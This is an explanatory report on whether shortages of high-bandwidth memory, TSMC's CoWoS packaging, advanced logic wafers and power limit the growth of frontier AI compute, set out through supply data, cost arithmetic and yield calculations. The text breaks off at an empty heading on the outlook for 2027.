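# Do shortages of memory, chip packaging and power slow frontier AI scaling?

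## What does an AI chip need, and when does one part hold back the rest?

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. The leading AI developers use hundreds of thousands of these chips. "Compute" means both the computing capacity that the chips provide and the amount of calculation done with it. Frontier AI scaling is the yearly growth in the compute that the leading developers use for research, training new models and serving models to customers.

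That growth depends on physical goods that very few companies can make. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes chip production as a series of interdependent steps in which the slowest step limits growth. At various times, analysts have identified that step as memory, chip packaging, the most advanced silicon wafers or electric power. Whether any of them has slowed AI depends on how the parts fit together and on what "slow" means.

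### From wafer to data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but don't manufacture them. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer then sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For nearly all AI chips, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC builds the circuits in hundreds of steps on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon 300 millimeters across. Each wafer yields dozens of rectangular pieces called dies. The dies that do the arithmetic are called logic dies, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced ones.

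A logic die is only useful if data reaches it fast enough. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) is too slow, so chip designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make practically all of it. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on one piece of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, gives TSMC about 90 percent of the advanced packaging market too. Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip contains two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters each and 192 gigabytes of HBM.

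These parts enter production at different times. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be on hand when packaging starts, at least 8 weeks before the chip ships. These lead times are modeling assumptions, and Epoch AI's documents give different figures for logic. Its *Methodology* uses 10 weeks, counted from the finished wafer, and its *FAQ* uses 12. The order of the steps is more certain than the number of weeks. With lead times of 16 and 8 weeks, a chip that ships at the end of December needs its logic in early September and its memory by early November. If the memory doesn't arrive in November, shipments fall short around the new year, and the logic dies already made for those chips have to wait.

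After packaging, the chips go to contract manufacturers. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as firms that assemble and test its final products. The chips go onto boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks, which then need a building with cooling, networking and electricity. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a site with 100,000 such chips needs about 200 megawatts. Without enough power, the chips sit in warehouses. Power differs from the other inputs in that no single supplier controls it. Akimitsu describes the American bottleneck as a queue in which a typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid.

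### The binding constraint

For a given chip design, the amount of each part per chip is fixed. Two logic dies with no memory do not make a slower chip; they make no chip at all. One can therefore write the number of chips that the industry can finish in a period as

output = min(logic/l, memory/m, packaging/p)

where logic, memory and packaging are the amounts available in that period, and the small letters are the amounts that one finished chip uses up. Each fraction is the number of chips for which that part would suffice, and "min" picks the smallest of the three. The part with the smallest fraction is the binding constraint: it sets total output, and more of any other part adds nothing.

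Take a quarter in which there is logic for 100 chips, packaging for 80 and memory for 60.

| Change in supply | Logic for | Packaging for | Memory for | Chips finished | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | Memory |
| Logic doubles | 200 | 80 | 60 | 60 | Memory |
| Memory doubles | 100 | 80 | 120 | 80 | Packaging |

Doubling the logic adds no chips, while doubling the memory raises output only from 60 chips to 80, the most the packaging supply allows.

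In the starting case, 40 chips' worth of logic dies go into storage, and manufacturers can still make some of the missing chips if memory becomes plentiful a few months later. Unused time on a packaging line, however, can't be saved for later. A brief memory shortage may therefore delay chip production more than it reduces the total, provided that the packaging lines have enough spare capacity to catch up afterwards.

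The small letters depend partly on waste. When a package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are lost with it, so the share of packages that work affects how much of all three inputs each working chip uses. Epoch AI models this share for the B200 as between 65 and 95 percent. Each working chip uses up about 295 gigabytes of memory at 65 percent and about 202 at 95 percent. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would cut memory use per working chip by almost a third, without any new memory factories.

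Designers can also change the values of the letters in the formula. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 carries 288, more than three times as much, though the H100's memory is an older and slower kind. The formula works well over a few months, while chip designs and factories stay the same. It is much less accurate over several years, because companies redesign their chips around whatever is scarce.

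### Fewer chips or dearer chips

Some shortages barely reduce the number of AI chips made, because AI chip companies can outbid other buyers for the scarce part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls leading-edge logic a "softer constraint" for this reason. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. AI chips already take most of the supply of HBM and advanced packaging, so outbidding other buyers would add little, and more output has to wait for new capacity.

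Even a doubling of memory prices seems unlikely, on its own, to put off many buyers of Nvidia's B200. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that when the price of an input rises by one percent, the cost of the product rises by one percent times the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory in each chip at $2,900, or about 45 percent of the production cost. If the price of memory doubled, a B200 would cost about $9,300 to make. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 80 percent on the chip, which implies a selling price of around $32,000. Nvidia could absorb the whole increase and still keep a margin of about 71 percent, or it could pass the increase on by charging 9 percent more.

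Akimitsu concludes that a lack of a cheap but essential input would threaten the AI industry, while a higher price for it would hardly matter. The example is gallium, which makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. Memory costs much more, but it is still a small enough share of what customers pay for the finished chip that a similar argument holds. In the toy case, at most sixty chips can be made that quarter at any price, so bidding only decides who gets them. Rising prices are therefore weak evidence that AI is losing compute, since they appear in both kinds of shortage. One has to check whether the total number of chips fell short.

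### Stock, flow and doubling time

"AI compute" can refer to a flow, the capacity of the new chips that makers ship in a quarter or a year, or to a stock, all the capacity in place, including old chips. Analysts usually measure both in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and Epoch AI warns that performance in use can differ.

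Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year since 2015. At that pace, total compute can grow 2.5 times a year while the number of chips grows only about 1.6 times, so factories need to expand less than the growth in compute suggests.

A parts shortage reduces annual shipments of compute immediately but affects the stock accumulated over the years more gradually. Suppose that makers ship 100 units of compute this year, after 40 last year, 16 the year before, and so on, with shipments growing 2.5-fold each year. The stock is then about 167 units, 84 percent of it from the last two years, so retiring old chips hardly changes the total. If a shortage holds next year's shipments at 100 units instead of 250, the stock still grows by 60 percent, to 267 units instead of 417. Reports of stalled growth and rapid growth can therefore both be correct, depending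 on whether they measure shipments or the stock. Not all of the stock is in use, since chips that have reached the customer may still be waiting for installation or power.

Growth per year translates into a doubling time by the formula

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where g is the factor by which the quantity grows in a year and ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2.5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the flow of new compute since 2024, means a doubling about every 9 months. Growth of 4 times a year means a doubling every 6 months. The gap between 9 months and 6 may look modest, but it compounds: after two years the faster path has multiplied compute by 16 and the slower one by just over 6.

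### What "slow" can mean

People who say that shortages slow AI down may mean that makers produce fewer chips than they would with enough parts, that compute grows more slowly than it used to, or that AI systems reach some level of ability later than they otherwise would.

Only the claim about growth rates can be settled by measurement alone, because it compares one period with another. It is also the least informative about shortages. Epoch AI estimates that the flow of new compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT, so growth of 2.5 times a year is slower. But a rush can fade without any part running short. A shortage can also leave the growth rate unchanged. For example, demand might have pushed growth from 2.5 times a year to 4 if a lack of memory hadn't held it at 2.5, in which case the shortage would have prevented many chips from being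 made.

Estimating how many chips a shortage prevented requires a counterfactual, the number that would have been made without it. That number can't be observed and is easy to get wrong, because it depends on which limit would have come next. In the toy case, there is logic for 100 chips, packaging for 80 and memory for 60. The memory shortage therefore prevented 20 chips, not 40, since packaging would have stopped production at 80. If data centers had power for only 65 chips, the shortage would have reduced the number of chips in use by just 5. If buyers had money for only 60, it would have made no difference.

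Assessing the claim about capabilities requires the same counterfactual, plus an estimate of how compute affects what AI systems can do. When compute grows 2.5 times a year, a developer with half the compute it would have had is about 9 months behind on compute, but its models may be less far behind. The developer may protect research and training by limiting customers' use instead, or better algorithms may make up part of the difference. The shortage may also fall mostly on smaller companies and have little effect on the frontier.

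If a shortage delays AI development, the result is unplanned pacing, which is a slowdown that physical or economic limits cause and no one chose. Developers or governments that pause deliberately do so for a purpose and can set the terms, but a memory shortage ends when supply catches up, whether or not anyone has used the time.

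## How did chip packaging become the limit, and how did it ease?

Advanced packaging was the first major bottleneck in AI chip production after the rush of 2023. Epoch AI dates the bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025 and finds that it eased during 2025, when memory became the tighter constraint. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, but it was short again by mid-2026.

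### How CoWoS works

The name chip-on-wafer-on-substrate describes the order of assembly. TSMC starts with a silicon wafer that carries wiring but no processor circuits. This wafer will become the interposer, a thin layer beneath the logic and memory that connects them. Machines place finished logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer and join each one to the wiring through thousands of tiny solder bumps. TSMC then cuts the wafer into pieces, each with its own set of dies, and bonds each piece to a substrate, a small board that spreads the silicon's fine connections out to a spacing that an ordinary circuit board can match.

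Ordinary packaging puts the die directly on the substrate, without an interposer, which works for chips with a modest number of connections to memory. But each HBM stack in Nvidia's B200 has 1,024 data connections, and the chip has eight stacks, so more than 8,000 data wires have to cross the few millimeters between memory and logic. The wires on a normal substrate are too wide to fit. A designer who can't get CoWoS therefore can't use conventional packaging for the same chip.

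The interposer also has to be big enough to carry everything. Chipmakers measure its size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 860 square millimeters. In October 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said the company was making five-reticle packages in volume and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's earnings call. By area alone, a 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 16 five-reticle interposers, but fewer than six fourteen-reticle ones. Analysts count packaging capacity in wafers a month, and a given number of wafers yields fewer chips as packages get larger, although each chip does more.

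### A shortage during a very fast expansion

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. The first three rows below are year-end estimates that Epoch AI takes from the industry site SemiWiki and the market research firm TrendForce. The last two rows are less reliable because they come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter item that relays reporting from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

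| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | 1.4 times |

These growth rates use the middle of each range. Using the extremes, capacity grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 in 2024 and 1.6 to 2.1 in 2025. Annual output lags behind year-end capacity because new lines run for only part of the year. If capacity rose in a straight line between the year-end figures, TSMC packaged about 310,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025, roughly twice as many.

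The shortage was thus worst at the end of the year in which capacity grew fastest. Epoch AI found that four American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, leaving very little for other customers. Any growth the shortage prevented would have been on top of an expansion of well over 100 percent.

Packaging eased only in relative terms. On a call in October 2025, TSMC's management described AI capacity as very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to a summary by VectorShift. Memory could still have been the binding constraint at the time. Designers order their parts in matching amounts, so packaging lines can be nearly full while a shortage of memory limits the number of finished chips.

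Nine months later Wei was blunter, saying on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". CoWoS was still in short supply late in the third quarter, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. TSMC has considered raising the price of CoWoS by 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. That would add less than 7 percent to the cost of an AI chip's components, because memory made up about two-thirds of that cost by the end of 2025 and packaging is only part of the rest.

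TSMC, which sells the scarce packaging, measures the shortage against what its customers say they want. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Every chief executive plans aggressively, and the combined plans exceed what the market will take. TSMC therefore discounts the forecasts and checks data centers' progress to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. The gap between orders and capacity probably overstates how many more chips the industry would have used.

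### Why packaging lines can grow faster than wafer fabs

A new wafer fab takes two to three years to build, Wei said in April 2026, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. For packaging equipment, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months. If a building is ready, TSMC can plausibly have a packaging line running about a year after ordering it. Packaging lines also don't need the most advanced lithography machines, because the wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the transistors of a modern processor.

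Packaging costs less to expand, too. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It set aside 70 to 80 percent for advanced manufacturing processes and 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That is at most about $13 billion for packaging, against at least $42 billion for advanced processes. If the estimate for the end of 2026 is right, this smaller sum helps pay for nearly doubling CoWoS capacity within a year.

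Packaging can be spread across several sites and companies. TSMC lists packaging plants in Taichung, Zhunan, Chiayi and Tainan. According to Roadshowing's summary of a TSMC call, the company also plans two in Arizona, where a partner has already begun to build its own. AsiaAI.FYI reports that the American packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC take on work that TSMC has no room for. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside assembly and test companies were adding capacity.

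TSMC has good reason to let other companies do packaging. Packaging brought in slightly more than 10 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, while most of the rest came from wafers. A customer who can't get a chip packaged has no use for the wafer. When an analyst asked about EMIB, Intel's rival technology, which connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, Wei welcomed it because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

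Advanced packaging expanded quickly even though it is nearly a monopoly, because TSMC's own wafer sales depended on the expansion. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to about 1.2 firms of equal size, while HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4. A high score is a poor guide to how fast supply grows, but it does mean that a fire, an earthquake or a blockade at one company could stop most of the world's AI chip production.

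Fewer than two in a hundred of TSMC's CoWoS packages now fail, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). If that holds for the largest packages as well, better yields can add only a percent or two to output, and further growth has to come from new lines.

### How much of the supply AI chips use

Chip designers don't report how many wafers they buy, so Epoch AI estimates their use from chip sales. It first estimated how many chips each of the four designers sold in 2025, mostly by dividing revenue by an assumed average price. For Nvidia and AMD, it added chips and parts that went into inventory, because these use up supply before the finished product is sold. It then converted the totals into logic wafers, packaging wafers and memory, using the size of each die, the number of packages that fit on a wafer and the share that fails. Finally, it divided the results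 by world supply, measuring the supply of each part over the earlier period when makers of 2025's chips would have needed it.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from every range and calculates the shares. The published figure is the middle result. In 2025, the four designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90 percent of its HBM supply by value, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge logic.

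World supply in the relevant periods was about 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers and 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers, so the shares correspond to roughly 400,000 logic wafers and at least 520,000 packaging wafers. AI chips used more packaging wafers than logic wafers because the interposer has to extend under the memory as well as the processor. To make twice as many AI chips in 2025, the four companies would have needed another 12 percent of the world's advanced logic, which was going into phones and computers. They would also have needed another half a million packaging wafers, far more than the rest of the world's supply.

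An error in the assumed chip price, the number of packages per wafer or TSMC's estimated capacity would make the estimated shares wrong. Companies also don't disclose what their inventories contain, so Epoch AI assumes, for example, that half of the unfinished stock is bare logic dies and half is chips that already have memory and packaging. It leaves out inventories at Google and Amazon, which probably makes their use look too low. The main contrast would hold even if AI chips' true share of logic were double the estimate, since they would still have used only about a quarter of the logic supply, compared with nearly all of the packaging.

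The errors matter more for a smaller discrepancy. Epoch AI's chip components explorer of May 2026 puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at roughly 80 to 85 percent, compared with over 90 percent in the higher estimate. Timing probably explains most of the difference. The higher figure covers a whole year that began with almost no spare capacity, whereas the lower one covers the period after TSMC had expanded. For example, hypothetical quarterly shares of 98, 95, 88 and 83 percent would average 90 percent when weighted by capacity, which grew through the year. Estimates of capacity at the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, and that uncertainty alone could shift a share by several points in either direction.

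### Leading-edge logic and the move to 3 nanometers

Logic was the softer constraint because AI chip designers could, in principle, outbid phone makers for wafers, but TSMC doesn't auction them. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company does not "play favorites" among its customers, and in July he ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold price increases. AI can still gain share, but mostly as TSMC allocates new capacity.

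TSMC's sales in 2026 fit that description. Its revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $46.7 billion in the third, and high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other processors, accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase. That category's share of revenue rose from 61 to 68 percent. The smartphone share fell from 26 to 21 percent, but smartphone revenue still grew slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion.

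The 12 percent figure also doesn't distinguish between processes from 3 to 5 nanometers, and AI chips are moving from the older end of that range to the newer. Most AI chips of 2025 were at the older end. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell use improved versions of the 5-nanometer process, and Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5 nanometers. Their successors, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350, are moving to 3 nanometers, where they compete with phone processors for a smaller pool of wafers. They also compete with other parts of the AI build-out, because the bottom dies of some HBM stacks and some of the ordinary processors that work alongside AI chips now use the 3-nanometer process.

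The 3-nanometer process brought in 25 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 30 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. Combined with the rise in total revenue, this implies that 3-nanometer revenue grew about 70 percent in two quarters, though part of that may reflect higher prices. Even so, Chen's September report lists 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer wafers as short alongside CoWoS, with Nvidia and Apple holding most of the capacity and Amazon gaining some for its own AI chips.

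TSMC has changed a long-standing practice in response. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once that process reaches its planned size, and puts its money into the next one. In April 2026 it announced three additional 3-nanometer fabs and named AI as the reason. In October it added a fourth, as 张 reported:

| Location | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
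| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027, earlier than first planned |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

TSMC left its 2026 capital budget unchanged in October even as it raised its sales growth forecast to 44 percent, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. Extra spending that late in the year could have done little to increase supply in 2026. Until the first Tainan fab opens, TSMC can add 3-nanometer wafers only by getting more out of its existing lines and by converting 5-nanometer equipment, and the conversion reduces capacity for older AI chips.

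## Why is high-bandwidth memory short, and how bad is the shortage?

Memory replaced packaging as the tighter limit on AI chips during 2025. By late 2026 the shortage covered nearly every kind of DRAM, and ordinary DRAM cost about five times as much as a year earlier. HBM production is hard to expand because each gigabyte uses roughly two to three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Until new factories open, most of the wafers for additional HBM have to be diverted from the supply for phones, PCs and servers.

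### How memory makers build a stack

To generate each word, an AI chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, and a stored record of the conversation so far. The chip often spends more time waiting for this data than calculating, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025). Designers have therefore kept adding high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's A100 to a planned 1,024 on its Rubin Ultra.

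HBM begins as a wafer of DRAM circuits, much like other memory. The maker etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that carry data and power up the stack of chips. It then mounts the wafer on a temporary carrier, grinds down its back to expose the vias, and puts solder bumps on both faces. Only wafers for the top layer can skip the vias, because nothing sits above that layer.

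Manufacturers then stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die, a logic chip that links the stack to the processor. The finished stack can't be taller than the logic die beside it, and for the HBM3 generation the industry standard allows 720 micrometers. Twelve DRAM dies and the base die therefore get about 55 micrometers each, including solder, which is a fourteenth of the thickness of an ordinary wafer. Silicon that thin warps and cracks easily. SK Hynix melts the solder in all the layers at once and seals the stack in a single step, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately, which takes longer.

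The machines that bond the layers have also been a chokepoint. The South Korean company Hanmi had a near monopoly on them until SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival. In April 2025 Hanmi responded by pulling its service engineers out of SK Hynix's factories. The rival's machines hadn't arrived, and a batch from another supplier didn't work for twelve-layer stacks. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back. Patel and colleagues thought SK Hynix would otherwise have had to stop shipping within months, if not weeks.

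A maker that can build HBM stacks may still be unable to sell them to Nvidia, because chip designers test each maker's product before buying in volume, a step called qualification. They have reason to be strict, since HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centers. Only three companies make HBM, so a failed qualification can cut off a large part of a designer's possible supply.

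### Yield and wafer area

If each bond succeeds with probability y, and one bad bond ruins the stack, then a stack with n bonds works with probability yⁿ.

| DRAM layers (one bond each) | Good stacks at 99% per bond | Good stacks at 98% per bond |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% |
| 16 | 85% | 72% |

When the success rate of each bond drops by one percentage point, the share of twelve-layer stacks that work drops by about ten points, and each failed stack wastes its good dies. Nvidia's B300 carries eight of these stacks, or 96 DRAM dies. Supplying them takes about 108 dies if 99 percent of bonds succeed, and about 122 if 98 percent do. Real losses rise faster with height than this calculation suggests, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve. Patel and colleagues think that makers lose more at the wafer stage than in stacking, because it is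 hard to make vias that deliver enough power to the upper layers.

The vias also take up room on the die. SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary memory for PCs and servers, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter, and its HBM3 stores 0.16. By area alone, a gigabyte of HBM therefore needs 1.85 times as much silicon as a gigabyte of DDR4. The ratio rises to 2.1 if 89 percent of stacks work, and to 2.4 if 78 percent do. If HBM wafers also yield a fifth fewer working dies than ordinary wafers, the ratio is between 2.6 and 3. The last step is a guess because makers keep their yields secret, and the density figures come from one company's older products.

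Even at the lower ratios, moving wafers to HBM reduces the world's supply of memory, even when every factory is running at full capacity. If 100 wafers would each give one unit of ordinary DRAM, converting ten of them to HBM at a ratio of 2.1 cuts ordinary DRAM to 90 units and adds fewer than 5 units of HBM, so total output drops by about 5 percent. Conversion also requires extra machines to etch, fill and expose the vias, and Patel and colleagues call these machines the main bottleneck in the switch.

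### How the shortage spread to phones and PCs

In September 2025 the three big memory makers were already giving most of their advanced capacity to HBM and high-end server memory, which left less for PCs, phones and other consumer products, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025). HBM's use of wafers explains only part of the shortage that followed, because AI companies also began to buy far more ordinary DRAM.

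AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other software, need more CPUs, the conventional processors that work alongside AI chips. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, finds that AI data centers used to have four GPUs for each CPU and now have two, with the ratio heading toward one to one. Each CPU in Nvidia's newest racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, roughly three times as much as before. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's findings, states that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory for PCs and servers, grew sixfold, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell.

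The shortage of ordinary DRAM then made HBM harder to get. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5, the current standard memory, would earn makers more in 2026 than HBM3E, the kind in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If that happens, a maker earns less by switching a wafer from DDR5 to HBM3E, unless HBM buyers pay more. TrendForce now thinks they will, and its *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) suggests that HBM contract prices could rise 70 to 140 percent in 2027.

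Counterpoint puts the average price of all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit. Epoch AI estimates that the 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's B200 cost $2,900, or about $1.89 per gigabit. So the average DRAM buyer was by then paying about as much per gigabit as Nvidia had paid for the fastest memory on the market.

AI companies won most of these bidding contests. TrendForce expects HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, to take 51 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026. By a broader count, *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts data centers' share of memory output at about 70 percent. Phone makers have had to cut production, which TrendForce forecasts will fall by 15 to 20 percent in 2026, according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price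 3Q26* reports that phone brands accepted almost any price memory makers quoted in the first half of the year. By the third quarter they had begun to bargain, because phones were selling poorly and the brands' memory stocks were growing.

The shortage looks small when measured as the gap between supply and demand. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) estimates that DRAM supply fell only 1 to 2 percent short of demand in 2026. That figure probably leaves out demand for phones and PCs that high prices had already eliminated. It also fits a market in which few buyers can do without memory. A server is useless without it, so even a small gap makes buyers bid up prices until some of them drop out.

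AI developers can get ordinary DRAM by outbidding phone makers, as they did for much of 2026, but they have almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM. To make more HBM, manufacturers have to convert wafers, add machines that make through-silicon vias, and qualify the finished stacks, and more money alone can't get any of this done within a quarter.

### Prices and profits in 2025 and 2026

The shortage developed quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, DRAM prices were falling and the industry's revenue shrank by 5.5 percent. In September, TrendForce still expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 8 to 13 percent in the fourth quarter. It raised the forecast to 18 to 23 percent in October, but prices rose by 45 to 50 percent, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

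| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM contract price, change on previous quarter | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | $155 billion |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | $193 billion |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% | – |

All the prices come from TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* reports those for the first half of 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives the third quarter's, and 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026) gives the fourth's. The second- and third-quarter figures are also forecasts, but the revenue column suggests they were about right or somewhat low, since makers shipped only modestly more memory.

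Multiplying the increases from the end of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 gives a price 4.9 to 5.6 times that of a year earlier. Counterpoint reports that DRAM revenue grew by 369 percent over the year, while bit shipments grew by only about 4 percent. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. HBM, whose price rose less, would explain why this average is below the first estimate.

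DRAM makers' revenue nearly quintupled in a year on a similar volume, so most of the increase was profit. They took in $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Even if they made no profit that quarter and their costs then rose by a fifth, about 74 percent of their revenue a year later would have been profit. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* projects that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

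AI chip designers were already spending much more on HBM before most of this increase. Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM made up about $20 billion of the difference. Memory rose from about half of the component cost to two-thirds, largely because each chip carried more of it, so their HBM spending must have grown from roughly $12 billion to $32 billion. HBM also became scarce even though new American export controls had closed off sales to China, a major customer. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone, before the controls ended those sales, and American demand soon absorbed the supply.

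### HBM4 and Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia's Rubin chips use HBM4, a new generation of memory that is harder to make. In May 2025 TrendForce expected it to cost over 30 percent more than its predecessor, according to the firm's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. That estimate is now out of date. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a TrendForce price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times the price Epoch AI's figures imply for the memory in a B200.

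At those prices, the memory in a B200 would cost between $4,600 and $8,450. The increase would equal 5 to 17 percent of the chip's estimated selling price, and buyers would probably still pay it. But they also need ordinary DRAM and flash, and TrendForce expects memory of all kinds to take 68 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027.

The best news for supply has come from Samsung. According to Patel and colleagues, it had the worst HBM yields of the three makers in 2025, and the wafers it lost made ordinary DRAM scarcer too. It then began mass production of HBM4 early. In the second quarter of 2026 its bit shipments grew faster than those of SK Hynix and Micron, and its HBM4 shipments rose again in the third quarter. Counterpoint reports that customers have responded well and that Samsung may become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. Samsung is already the largest DRAM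 maker, with 38 percent of revenue, so it has the most wafers to convert to HBM.

A capable third supplier also makes Nvidia less dependent on SK Hynix. But HBM4 needs wafers just as HBM3E did, and Samsung's gains come partly at the expense of other memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) warned in July that HBM and SOCAMM, a compact memory module for AI servers, were taking a growing share of wafers and reducing the supply of standard server modules. Rubin systems use both HBM and large amounts of ordinary DRAM, so increasing the supply of one can worsen the shortage of the other.

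### Will the shortage get worse in 2027?

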